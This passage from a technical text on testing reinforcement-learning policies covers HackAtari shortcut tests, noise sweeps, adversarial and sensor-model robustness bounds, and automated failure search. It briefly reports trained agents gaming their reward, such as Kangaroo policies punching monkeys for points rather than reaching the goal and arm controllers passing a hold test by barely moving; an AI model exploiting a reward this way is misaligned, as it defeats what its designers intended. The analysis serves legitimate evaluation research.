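Freezing the opponent is a better test than hiding it because each explanation predicts where the paddle will go. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 20 and is frozen there, and the ball will arrive at height 60. A policy that follows the ball moves to 60, while one that follows the opponent stays near 20 and misses. Hiding the opponent removes part of the policy's input, and a policy may fail for many reasons when that happens. Even with freezing, the score shows only that the ball got past. A plot of the policy's paddle height against the heights of the ball and the opponent would show which one it was following.

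In the *HackAtari* experiments, policies trained with PPO averaged 16.0 in the original game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. PPO policies that trained against the frozen opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the same kind of network can win the altered game from the same kind of image. When the SCoBots researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects that their policy could use, it learned to play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent, which shows that it did not need that cue.

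### Seventeen games and a comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues asked how common such failures are. By 2025, HackAtari had grown from 50 variations of 16 games to more than 224 variations of 33. They tested pixel-based policies from six training methods, and several kinds of policy that use lists or masks of objects as input. Most of the policies were already publicly available. Policies were normally trained on 200 million frames of the original game, although some of the mask-based ones had only 40 million. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variations each, 30 episodes per game and at least three random seeds. The paper's main text reports 30 variations, but the appendix lists 32.

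For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The main text gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had skipped a phase, stopped playing or had technical trouble, but it doesn't explain the 134.

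The measure of success is the performance change

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{\lvert M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}\rvert}$$

where M is the player's score, R is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. A value of −1 means that the player has lost its whole advantage over random play. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 in both versions. The PPO policy's fall from 18 to −15 is therefore a change from 38.6 to 5.6 points above random, or −85 per cent.

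IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once, produced the most robust pixel policies, but they still lost more than half their performance on 10 of the 15 games. The other pixel methods generally did worse. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15. People improved on 13 games and did slightly worse on BankHeist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The table shows scores in the original and altered games for some of the tests.

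| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
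| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| BankHeist, two banks replaced by police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, four of the six pixel methods produced policies that made almost no crossings once the traffic had stopped. IMPALA's Pong policy, however, which was weaker to begin with, did only slightly worse against the frozen opponent, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

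Blüml and colleagues caution that the percentages can mislead because they compare each player only with its own earlier score. People improved by about 55 per cent in Pong, but their score of −12.2 was nearly as heavy a defeat as the PPO policy's −15. In Breakout, IMPALA lost three quarters of its performance and still scored seven times as much as people did. In Boxing, people improved by about half but scored below random play in both versions. IMPALA's ten large losses include Bowling, although its raw score there rose from 45 to 62. The formula counts this as a loss of 57 per cent because random play scored even higher, 63 in the original and 90 in the variation. The study is good evidence that policies are fragile, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with people in absolute terms.

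It isn't clear why IMPALA is relatively robust. Blüml and colleagues think the training method is probably responsible, including its smoother updates and the way it collects data. A more capable network could also contribute. According to the paper's main text, IMPALA has a more complex network than all the others, but according to the appendix, PPO's network is IMPALA-style too. If the appendix is right, the network can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did much worse.

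### Not every collapse is a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues interpret the drops as evidence that the policies consistently rely on shortcuts. Their variations are more mixed than this interpretation suggests.

Kangaroo is the clearest exception, because the altered game exposes a fault in the reward rather than a misleading cue. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing. Policies therefore tend to stay at the bottom and punch, and they score zero when HackAtari removes the monkeys. They maximised the reward they were given, like the travel agent that books overpriced trips. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the fault by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey, after which their SCoBots completed the level.

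Kangaroo also shows how much a score of zero can depend on training. In the 2024 HackAtari study, PPO policies scored zero in the version without monkeys and coconuts even when they trained on it, and so did random play. A policy that never reaches the joey by chance gets no reward to learn from. With 10 million frames of training, the version without dangers was harder to learn than the original, although it is easy for a person.

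Other variations aren't clearly easier. The BankHeist change adds pursuers but also raises the reward for each robbery. Ms. Pac-Man's new maze lowered people's performance by about 37 per cent, so it isn't a simplification by the researchers' definition, although they conclude that all 15 variations are. They suspect the drop came from fatigue, since most participants were already doing slightly worse before the maze changed, or from memorised routes that no longer worked. In Asterix, swapping the character for Obelix raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218. Random play also scored about nine times as much after the swap, which suggests that it changes the points available as well as the picture.

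Small choices in how a task is changed can reverse the result. HackAtari has a second version of Freeway with stopped cars, and its label suggests that they stand at the edge of the screen. In this version, the PPO policy made 39 crossings, more than in the original, while IMPALA made only 11. An evaluator who used only the first version would have concluded that IMPALA copes with stopped traffic and PPO doesn't. Using only the second would have led to the opposite conclusion, so evaluators need more than one variation per suspected cue.

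### Unfamiliar screens and human advantages

A critic could say that a screen that looks easier to a person may just differ from the screens the network was trained on. A red paddle makes Breakout no harder, but if the network has never received those pixel values, its output may be close to arbitrary. The frozen opponent may also produce unfamiliar screens, because in the original game its paddle is rarely far from the ball's height when the ball is coming back.

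Most colour changes barely affected policies that receive masks of the objects instead of the raw picture. In Boxing with a red player, where the PPO policy fell from 99 to −1, one mask-based policy stayed at 96 and another went from 94 to 80. But Blüml and colleagues found that such policies still lost heavily on most changes to the gameplay, so strange colours were not the whole problem. In Pong, however, the same two policies kept most of their skill, ending at 12 against the frozen opponent.

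In the 2024 retraining results, PPO policies trained on the altered game beat those trained on the original in seven of nine variations, usually by a wide margin. This shows that the altered game could be learned from its pictures. It doesn't show why the original policies failed, because retraining corrects unfamiliarity with the altered game just as well as it corrects reliance on a shortcut.

A control would separate the two explanations more directly. An evaluator could give the opponent's paddle an unfamiliar colour but let it keep following the ball, which would change the picture and leave the cue valid. If the policy played well with the recoloured paddle and failed only when the paddle froze, the broken link between paddle and ball would be the better explanation. Beylier and colleagues used this kind of control when they recoloured Breakout's score display as well as its bricks.

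Whether the failure comes from a shortcut or from unfamiliarity sometimes matters less for deciding whether to deploy the policy than for fixing it. If the scrap yard is likely to receive grey batteries, an arm that shreds them is unacceptable under either explanation. But a shortcut calls for removing the cue from training or breaking its link with the right action, while unfamiliarity calls for adding whatever kind of variety the training lacked.

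The comparison with people is imperfect because people come to Freeway already knowing what a road is and that a parked car is harmless. Blüml and colleagues accept this and recommend building more such human assumptions into learned policies. Their argument uses people mainly to check that a change does not make the game harder, and prior knowledge weakens that check only to a limited extent. They also avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any game and so reveal little about adaptation.

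The study design is a more serious concern. Everyone played the original first, so they had practised for at least 25 minutes before the variation, and some of the improvement may be due to learning. Participants could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the variation, whereas the policies were frozen. The sample instruction page for Freeway also contains the sentence "All cars are stopped", so at least some people apparently knew about the change in advance. Giving half of the participants the variation first would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

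These weaknesses matter most where people's gains were small or their play was poor, as in Pong and Boxing. They matter less in Freeway, where people doubled their crossings and the rules make it clear that the changed task is easier. Blüml and colleagues add that the games are visually stylised, so the results may not carry over to realistic tasks, and that there is no common scale of difficulty for comparing drops in performance. They also warn that developers may eventually tune their policies to the published variations.

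### Results from October 2026

Newer policies can do much better on the same collection. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy the position of each object relative to one chosen object, the anchor, instead of a corner of the screen. In Atari games, the anchor is usually the player. If the player is at (3, 4) and a target is at (3, 9), the input for the target is (0, 5), and it stays the same if both move together. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn the same response again for every part of the screen.

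They trained five kinds of policy on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames each, with five seeds. Switching from absolute to relative positions raised a transformer network's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score. On the HackAtari variations, the network lost about 4 per cent of its performance with relative positions and 30 per cent with absolute positions. These losses are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because Derstroff and colleagues measure performance from the lowest possible return instead of from random play.

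The improvement is large, but some of it follows directly from the design. Shifting everything on the screen together leaves the input unchanged, so a test that does only this cannot make the policy act differently. The design does not remove the Pong shortcut. With the player's paddle as the anchor, the input still contains the opponent's height relative to it, which is the quantity the SCoBots tree relied on. A policy with this fault could still have a small average loss, and only the result for the frozen opponent would reveal the fault.

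Derstroff and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated table-football robot, with the ball as the anchor. It conceded 73 of 50,000 goals against the same network with absolute positions. This shows that relative positions help with continuous motor control, but winning matches does not test what a policy depends on.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026) makes interventions easier to build. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting its memory, so it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but can't move the ladders, which aren't stored there. JAXtari rewrites the games from scratch, which lets a tester change any rule in a few lines of code. It is also fast enough to train a PPO policy for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. The rewritten games are not exact copies, and the researchers do not expect a policy trained on the original software to work in them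 without retraining. However, they report that policies learn the same shortcuts in both versions, for example in Kangaroo and BankHeist.

In a first test on 15 games, PPO policies trained on the unmodified versions mostly performed worse on the modified ones and rarely better. This extends the earlier finding to more kinds of change, but not to newer training methods. Some of the possible changes could also lower the score of a policy that acts for the right reasons. For example, JAXtari can turn a bonus into a penalty, and a policy that keeps collecting the former bonus will score badly. Its input may not show that the rule has changed, so the policy may still have had the right reasons for collecting the bonus.

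## Tests with noisy observations, actions and models

A noise test disturbs the readings a policy receives, the actions it takes, or the physical properties of its surroundings. Dust on the sorting arm's lens, for example, disturbs its readings. Unlike interventions such as the frozen Pong opponent, a noise test doesn't change what the task contains. The evaluator wants to know how much disturbance the policy tolerates and how it fails beyond that point.

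### Where each disturbance enters

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of a decision process into five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

These factors give the probabilities of the starting state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. A distribution shift is a change in at least one of these factors. In the table, ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise.

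| Disturbance | What the tester does | Factor that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Adds σε to each reading, with a new ε at every step | $p(o \mid s)$ |
| Constant offset | Adds the same b to every reading in an episode | $p(o \mid s)$ |
| Action noise | Executes a + σε instead of a | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |
| Parameter noise in the environment | Varies masses, friction or similar quantities | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ |
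| Parameter noise in the network | Adds σε to the network's weights, or rounds them | $p(a \mid s,o)$ |
| Worst-case perturbation | Picks the most damaging change within a set limit | Any, most often $p(o \mid s)$ |

Action noise counts as a change in the transitions because *a* denotes the action the policy chose, and the same choice now leads to different next states.

Some shifts don't show up in the observations. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts on the left in 70 per cent of episodes, with a camera that shows the correct side. Later the robot starts on the left in only 30 per cent of episodes, but the camera image is now mirrored. The robot still appears on the left in 70 per cent of episodes, so an engineer who monitors only the images may not notice the change until the robot moves.

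### Running a noise sweep and reading the curve

In a noise sweep, the evaluator freezes the policy, picks one disturbance and measures the return at several strengths, starting from zero. Using the same starting states and random seeds at every strength makes the results easier to compare. Each point on the curve still needs a confidence interval, because a few unlucky episodes can produce a dip. It also helps to mark the noise level expected in use and the return of a policy that never receives the disturbed input. The Atari Model Zoo (2018), a public collection of trained policies, included an early sweep that added increasingly strong noise to the screen images and compared how the scores fell.

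If the return declines gradually as noise increases, the noise is probably worsening individual decisions, and the resulting losses in return add up. A sudden collapse suggests that errors lead to further errors. For example, one bad step tilts a walking robot into a posture it never encountered in training, and its next step is worse. Averaging can hide such collapses, because the mean return declines gradually if every episode fails completely but each at a different noise level. The evaluator should therefore also plot the individual returns.

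Sometimes the return recovers as the noise gets stronger. The noise may help the policy. For example, a Racetrack policy that stands still in certain cells might reach the goal more often if action noise pushed it out of them. But the recovery can also mean that the score no longer measures the intended skill.

Testing one frozen policy across a range of noise levels shows how much noise that policy tolerates. If a study instead trains a new policy at every noise level, its results show what training can achieve at each level, and neighbouring points on the curve may come from policies that work in quite different ways.

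### Changed actions and lost value

Suppose the sorting arm should shred items lighter than a threshold c and bin heavier ones, and its scale has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. For an item of weight x, the reading falls on the wrong side of the threshold with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|x-c|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An item 1 gram from the threshold gets the wrong action 2.3 per cent of the time if σ is 0.5 grams, and 15.9 per cent of the time if σ is 1 gram. An item exactly at the threshold has an even chance of either action, however good the scale is.

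Errors near the threshold are frequent, but each one loses little. If c is the best threshold, shredding and binning have equal value at c. Suppose the difference in value between the right and the wrong action grows by 2 for every gram of distance from c. If σ is 1 gram, the expected losses are as follows.

| Distance from threshold | Wrong action | Gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 46.0% | 0.2 | 0.09 |
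| 0.5 g | 30.9% | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1 g | 15.9% | 2 | 0.32 |
| 2 g | 2.3% | 4 | 0.09 |
| 3 g | 0.1% | 6 | 0.01 |

The arm chooses the wrong action twenty times as often for the item 0.1 grams from the threshold as for the item 2 grams away, but the expected loss is the same for both. If weights are spread evenly around the threshold, the share of wrong actions grows in proportion to the scale's noise, σ, and the loss in proportion to σ². The loss grows faster because a noisier scale also causes errors on items further from the threshold, where each error adds more loss.

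The number of changed actions can be a very poor measure of the damage. If the weights are spread evenly over the 10 grams around c, a scale with σ at 1 gram makes 8 per cent of actions wrong and loses 0.1 per item, or 10 in discounted return. In a yard where one item in a hundred is a battery, the dusty lens that hid one battery in five also lowered discounted return by 10, but it changed only 0.2 per cent of actions. An evaluator who counted changed actions would rate the scale forty times worse than the lens. Noise tests should therefore report the value lost as well as the share of actions changed.

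Switching between actions near a decision boundary can be harmful. A vehicle heading for a tree can pass it on either side, and at first the choice hardly matters. But if noise keeps reversing the choice, the vehicle zigzags towards the tree, and each reversal does more harm than the last.

A constant offset produces a different pattern of errors. A scale that always reads 1 gram too high leads to the wrong action for every item less than 1 gram below the threshold, and for no others. Averaging several readings reduces random noise but not the offset. If σ is 1 gram, averaging four independent readings halves it, and the error rate from noise alone, for items 1 gram from the threshold, falls from 15.9 to 2.3 per cent.

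### Random errors and constant offsets in a robotic hand

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, tested both kinds of error on policies for a robotic hand with 22 joints. The hand holds two parts and has to fit them together, putting a cap on a bottle or marker, or a plunger in a syringe. Each policy receives the hand's joint angles and the estimated position and direction of both parts, and its network has a memory of earlier inputs. In simulated training, every position estimate had a new random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per axis.

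For the tests, Pei and colleagues either increased this random error or added a constant offset to it for the whole episode. They compared the results with a separately trained policy that received only joint angles. The table shows the reward for the marker task.

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Noise as in training | 1,280 |
| Random error with a standard deviation of 3 cm | 964 |
| Usual random error plus a constant offset of 3 cm | 671 |
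| Policy that receives only joint angles | 338 |

The policy kept about three quarters of its reward under the random error and about half under the offset, although the two errors are similar in size. For the bottle and the syringe, performance stayed above 60 per cent with random errors of 3 centimetres. But with larger offsets, the syringe policy did worse than the one that received only joint angles. This kind of comparison is worth making in any noise test because it shows when a faulty sensor is worse than having no sensor.

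Pei and colleagues suggest that the memory of past joint angles makes the policies robust. Averaging over time would also explain why random errors did less harm than constant offsets. But training included random position errors and no constant ones, so offsets may have done more harm partly because they were unfamiliar. Training another policy with offsets would help to separate the two explanations. If it coped well, the policy could evidently work out the offset from the hand's joint angles as the fingers touched the parts.

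Neither noise test closely imitates the errors that occur when a finger covers a part. In a separate experiment with stationary objects, most valid position estimates were within 1.5 centimetres of the correct position, but severe occlusion sometimes caused much larger errors or made the tracker lose the object. When tracking fails on the real hand, the software can repeat the last accepted position for up to 120 camera frames, or four seconds, and the error grows as the part moves. The real hand still completed 48 of 60 assemblies. Replaying successful action sequences from the simulator without feedback completed only two of 60, so the policies depend on their observations.

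### Robustness to one change and not another

Wibowo and colleagues compiled results from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, to show how much the type of disturbance matters. In their table of PPO policies controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the return without noise was 5,751.

| Noise | Return at a standard deviation of 0.10 | Return at 0.15 |
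|---|---|---|
| On observations, during the test | 901 (−84%) | 616 (−89%) |
| On actions, during the test | 3,790 (−34%) | 3,072 (−47%) |
| On rewards, during training only | 6,812 (+18%) | 6,351 (+10%) |

Observation noise reduced the return far more than action noise of the same nominal strength. This doesn't prove that the policy is more sensitive to observation noise, because 0.10 may be a large error for a joint angle and a small one for a motor command. Wibowo and colleagues make the same point about equal standard deviations. With only two noise levels, we also can't tell whether the return fell gradually or collapsed somewhere below 0.10. The last row compares policies trained with noisy rewards to one trained without them. All of them ran without noise in the test, so this row doesn't show how noise affects a frozen policy.

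The ranking of methods can reverse from one type of change to another. On the simulated robotic hand tasks in RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, a training method called PIE-G lost about 30 per cent of its success rate under strong colour changes and 81 per cent under strong changes of camera view. Another method, SGQN, lost 64 per cent under the colour changes and 43 per cent under the camera changes. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the original performance off published graphs.

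Even two changes to the same factor can give opposite results. In a driving simulator, policies trained with SVEA did 8 per cent better than their reference in mildly altered weather and light, but 96 per cent worse on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues assign both changes to the starting state, because the weather and the roads are fixed when the episode begins. A repainted wall would also be a change to the starting state, while a tinted lens would be a change to the observation factor, although the policy might receive the same image from both. The taxonomy classifies changes by what the tester altered, which isn't always a good guide to how hard they are for the policy.

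Wibowo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which policies had to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 episodes they changed one of the five factors and let learning continue for another 150. They scored each policy from 0 to 1 on its success before and after the change and the speed of its recovery. DQN scored 0.84 when the obstacles began to move and 0.53 when the observations were shifted by one cell. PPO scored 0.39 and 0.73 on the same two changes. The scores varied widely between the five runs. They also measure how well a method relearns, so they are of little use for judging a policy that will stay frozen after deployment.

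The experiment also reports almost no immediate effect from each change before any relearning, with values between −0.020 and 0.004. But the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode after the change can shift it by at most 0.02. Freezing the policy and running many episodes under the new conditions would better measure the immediate effect.

Strong performance under one change is therefore no evidence of general robustness, and Wibowo and colleagues recommend that claims of robustness name the changes tested. They classified 11 earlier studies of robustness and adaptation and found that none tested a change in the observation factor or in how the policy is implemented. They chose these studies as illustrations, so the gap may not be typical of the field.

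### A recovery at high noise that was not better control

Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, give a detailed example of a rebound. They simulated two arms, each with two joints and six muscles. In the reaching task, one hand had to move 8 centimetres to one of eight targets. In the holding task, it had to stay still while random forces pushed it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 newtons in each direction. The noise in this study grows with the strength of the muscle command u, which lies between 0 and 1:

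$$\tilde u = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\bigl(u\,(1 + k\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The clip keeps the noisy command between 0 and 1, and k sets the noise level. Li and colleagues trained separate controllers for k = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Some controllers were a single recurrent network, and others were two smaller networks, with or without communication between them. At each noise level, they also varied how heavily training penalised energy use, and they trained ten controllers for every combination.

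A reach counted as successful if the hand ended within 2 centimetres of the target. A hold counted as successful if the variance of the hand's position stayed below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres, or a wobble of about 5 millimetres. The overall success rate is the product of the reach and hold success rates, so a controller that succeeds in 90 per cent of reaches and 50 per cent of holds scores 45 per cent.

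The single network did well with little or no noise. Its success rate dropped to between 38 and 53 per cent at k = 0.05 and 0.1, but rose again at 0.2. This curve alone might suggest that training with strong noise had produced a more robust way of controlling the arm.

Li and colleagues first separated the two parts of the score. Success at reaching stayed high at every noise level, so the dip and rebound in the score came from changes in success at holding.

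Li and colleagues then measured the muscles' energy use as the sum of their squared activations, averaged over time. Because the noise is proportional to the command, a controller can avoid most of it by barely activating the muscles. At k = 0.2, reducing a command from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the standard deviation of the random error from 0.1 to 0.01 and cuts the energy to a hundredth. At the highest noise level, the single-network controllers clustered at very low energy and movement. They kept the hand still mainly by adding little disturbance of their own, and the external pushes were too weak to move it far.

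A second measure compares muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions. For a pair with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the co-contraction index is

$$\frac{2\min(a_1,a_2)}{a_1+a_2}$$

The index is 1 if both muscles pull equally and close to 0 if one dominates. Two muscles at 0.5 brace the joint and two at 0.05 leave it almost limp, but both pairs have an index of 1, so the index has to be read together with the energy. Li and colleagues found low energy and a fairly high index in the single network at k = 0.2, which points to weak, balanced activation.

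Finally, they pushed harder on the hands without retraining the controllers. With forces of 1.5 newtons, three times as strong as in training, the rebound was still there. With 4 newtons, eight times as strong as in training, success in the high-noise region fell almost to zero. This fits the explanation, but forces that strong might overwhelm an active controller too. The energy measurements are more direct evidence. Another useful check would be to send no commands during the holding task. If the hand still passed, the task would not be testing stabilisation. A steady push would also be more revealing than these random forces, which average out to zero over time.

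At k = 0.2, the paired networks with no communication or instant communication showed the same weakness and also moved towards low energy. Those that communicated with a delay of 50 to 200 milliseconds kept using measurable energy and activated opposing muscles more selectively, which Li and colleagues read as continued active control. All the paired networks had similar success rates at this noise level, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the difference. Across all conditions, the single network succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time and a paired version with equally many parameters 87.6 per cent. The single network's average includes its results from the rebound, so it may overstate how well that design stabilises an arm.

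Low output can be acceptable. If the arm will never meet forces above 0.5 newtons, a controller that holds still with little effort meets the requirement, and most of the training settings explicitly rewarded low energy use. But the success rate doesn't show that the arm can resist stronger pushes.

### The largest observation error a policy can tolerate

Tests with random noise rarely reveal the most damaging error. Suppose a network's preference for an action is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, and all the weights have the same size w. Independent random errors of size σ mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by √10,000 × σw, or 100σw. If every error has the sign that does the most harm, the shift is 10,000σw, a hundred times as much. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen this way, usually by calculating how the network's output responds to each pixel. Finding one that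 works proves that the policy has a weakness, but failing to find one is little evidence that the policy is sound, because a better search might have succeeded.

Certified adversarial training tries to prevent such weaknesses by putting a provable limit on how far small perturbations can change a network's output. In 2024, Ezgi Korkmaz found side effects in Atari policies trained this way. The policies were sensitive to different directions of change than ordinary policies, and these sensitivities fluctuated much more over time.

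When the task has a complete mathematical model, an evaluator can calculate the worst case instead of searching for it. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, start from an acceptable loss Δ and ask how wrong the model of the sensors can be before the policy might lose more than that. They call this the Policy Observation Robustness Problem. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the policy receives observations instead of the state.) The sensor model $Z_0$ gives the probability of each observation in each state after each action. The answer is the largest δ for which

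$$V_{Z_0} - V_{Z'} \le \Delta \quad \text{for every } Z' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } Z_0$$

Here V is the policy's expected return under a given sensor model. A model Z′ is within δ of $Z_0$ if no probability differs by more than δ.

Suppose the sorting arm bins every item its camera classifies as a battery, one item in a hundred is a battery, and the camera misclassifies 1 per cent of each kind of item. If both error rates rise by δ, the arm loses 0.01 × 50δ per item by shredding more batteries and 0.99 × 1δ by binning more scrap. The total discounted loss is 100 × 1.49δ = 149δ. If the acceptable loss is 10, both error rates can rise by up to 10/149, or about 6.7 percentage points. The dusty lens caused the same loss of 10 by raising the error rate for batteries alone by 20 points. Every camera within the 6.7-point limit is therefore acceptable, but so are some that exceed it, such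 as the one with the dusty lens.

For a policy with memory, it matters whether the sensor's error can depend on the history. In the sticky variant of the problem, the error depends only on the state and the action, while in the non-sticky variant it can also depend on the history, as it might if the sensor's software used earlier readings. Kraske and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rover that can take a shortcut through sand. The rover can cross sand that is large-grained and smooth, or small-grained and angular, but gets stuck in the other two combinations. It measures the grain size first and then the texture, and either reading can be wrong.

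Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go around. If the rover has read the size correctly, a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has misread the size as small, the same false reading cancels that error and the rover goes around. In the sticky variant, raising the chance of a false "smooth" therefore hurts in one case and helps in the other. In the non-sticky variant, the sensor can err in whichever direction does harm each time. The tolerable δ is never larger in the non-sticky variant, so a limit calculated for that variant is also safe for the sticky one.

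Robust Interval Search finds δ by repeatedly halving an interval. This works because a larger δ only adds sensor models to the set, so the worst-case return can never improve as δ grows. For the sorting arm, the search tries δ = 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which all lose more than 10. At 0.0625, the loss is 9.3, so the limit lies between 0.0625 and 0.125, and the search continues there. It returns the lower end of the final interval, which is known to satisfy the requirement.

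For each δ, the algorithm finds the worst sensor model. The policy must be given as a finite-state controller, a set of memory nodes that each specify an action and, for every observation, the next node. Combining these nodes with the states of the task gives a Markov chain whose transition probabilities can vary within limits set by δ. In the non-sticky variant, the errors could depend on infinitely many histories, but Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to let them depend on the current node, so the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In the sticky variant, the same sensor model must apply at every node, and the computing time can grow exponentially.

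Kraske and colleagues report that their implementations handle problems with tens of thousands of states, and include case studies from robotics, medicine and operations research. The guarantees assume that the values are calculated exactly, but the implementations use near-optimal approximations for speed. The approach needs a finite list of states, observations and controller nodes, so it doesn't extend directly to a large neural network that receives camera images.

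The definition also excludes observations to which the original sensor model assigns zero probability. If an engineer models the arm's camera as perfect, the set of alternatives contains only that camera, and the search returns δ = 1, as if any error were tolerable. The original model therefore needs to assign a positive probability to every misreading that could occur in use. The limit can also permit rare disasters, because it concerns the average return. In the yard with one battery in 10,000 items, a tolerance of 10 allows both error rates to rise by almost 10 percentage points, and the extra battery fires account for only 0.05 of the loss.

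## Automated search for avoidable failures, and formal proof

In an automated search, a program picks each new test based on earlier results, whereas in a noise test a person decides beforehand what to disturb and by how much. The program may run thousands of tests in an hour, too many for anyone to watch, so it also needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether an episode counts as a failure.

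Software engineers call the difficulty of finding such a rule the oracle problem. For policies, the main complication is that a failed episode counts against a policy only if some other policy would have succeeded. If a test releases a spacecraft upside down just above the ground, every policy will crash it, so the crash can't be used to judge the policy being tested.

### Test cases and solvability

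Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define a test case as a pair x = (s₀, k). Here s₀ is the starting state and k is a key, or random seed, that fixes every chance event in the simulator. If the policy π always takes its most likely action, each test case produces exactly one trajectory, exec(x, π). The oracle applies a testing criterion TC to this trajectory:

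$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)) \in \{0,1\}$$

A value of 1 is a failure and 0 a pass. The case is solvable if some policy passes it.

Fixing the seed makes a failure repeatable, but a case can then count as solvable because a worse policy happens to pass it. For example, an arm that bins every toy passes the case of the toy with a hidden battery, even though shredding toys is the better policy as long as few of them contain batteries. When chance or hidden information matters, an evaluator should therefore repeat the case with many seeds and compare averages.

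*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes three sources of oracles: explicit safety properties, metamorphic testing and differential testing. They differ mainly in how well they separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

### Searching with a safety rule

A safety rule specifies an outcome that must not happen. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counts a failure in Cart Pole if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Such rules are easy to check automatically, but they don't distinguish avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

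*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for running such searches. The tool wraps a simulator's two standard functions, which reset the task and advance it by one step, so a tester can set the starting state or alter an observation without rewriting the simulator. In one demonstration, the researchers tested a publicly available Lunar Lander policy by varying only the initial push on the craft, and counted a crash or a flight off the screen as a failure.

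They compared random starts with two guided searches. An evolutionary search kept and varied the starts with the lowest rewards, and a fuzzer repeatedly made small changes to starts that had already revealed weaknesses. The policy landed safely from most starts. The guided searches found specific clusters of failures, while the random starts showed that the policy was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. A guided search can find more failures but still mislead about where they occur, because it keeps returning to places where it has already found some.

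Earlier work tried to correct this by rewarding variety. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the starting state with the lowest reward found for each cell. For Lunar Lander, the cells were defined by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. With 5,000 tests in Lunar Lander, the best of the paper's searches found about three times as many failures as random testing. MAP-Elites found about 30 per cent more in a walking task and at most 12 per cent more in a taxi task.

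The gain in variety depended on how Mazouni and colleagues measured it. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites covered almost three times as many kinds of failing behaviour as random testing, but the final states of its failures were up to 30 per cent closer together. They suggest that the craft first touched down in many different places and then crashed into the same edge of the landscape. An engineer might count these crashes as many faults or as one.

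Betten and colleagues tested whether failure cases were solvable by running several policies on each one. They trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games and counted a failure if the game ended within ten steps. They used cases from MDPFuzz, an existing fuzzer, that one strong policy had failed. They confirmed that 89 per cent of these cases were solvable in Seaquest, because at least one policy passed each of them, but only 38 per cent in Space Invaders. They suspect that many of the remaining Space Invaders cases were unsolvable. This is reasonable but unproven, because all the policies came from the same training script and could share a weakness.

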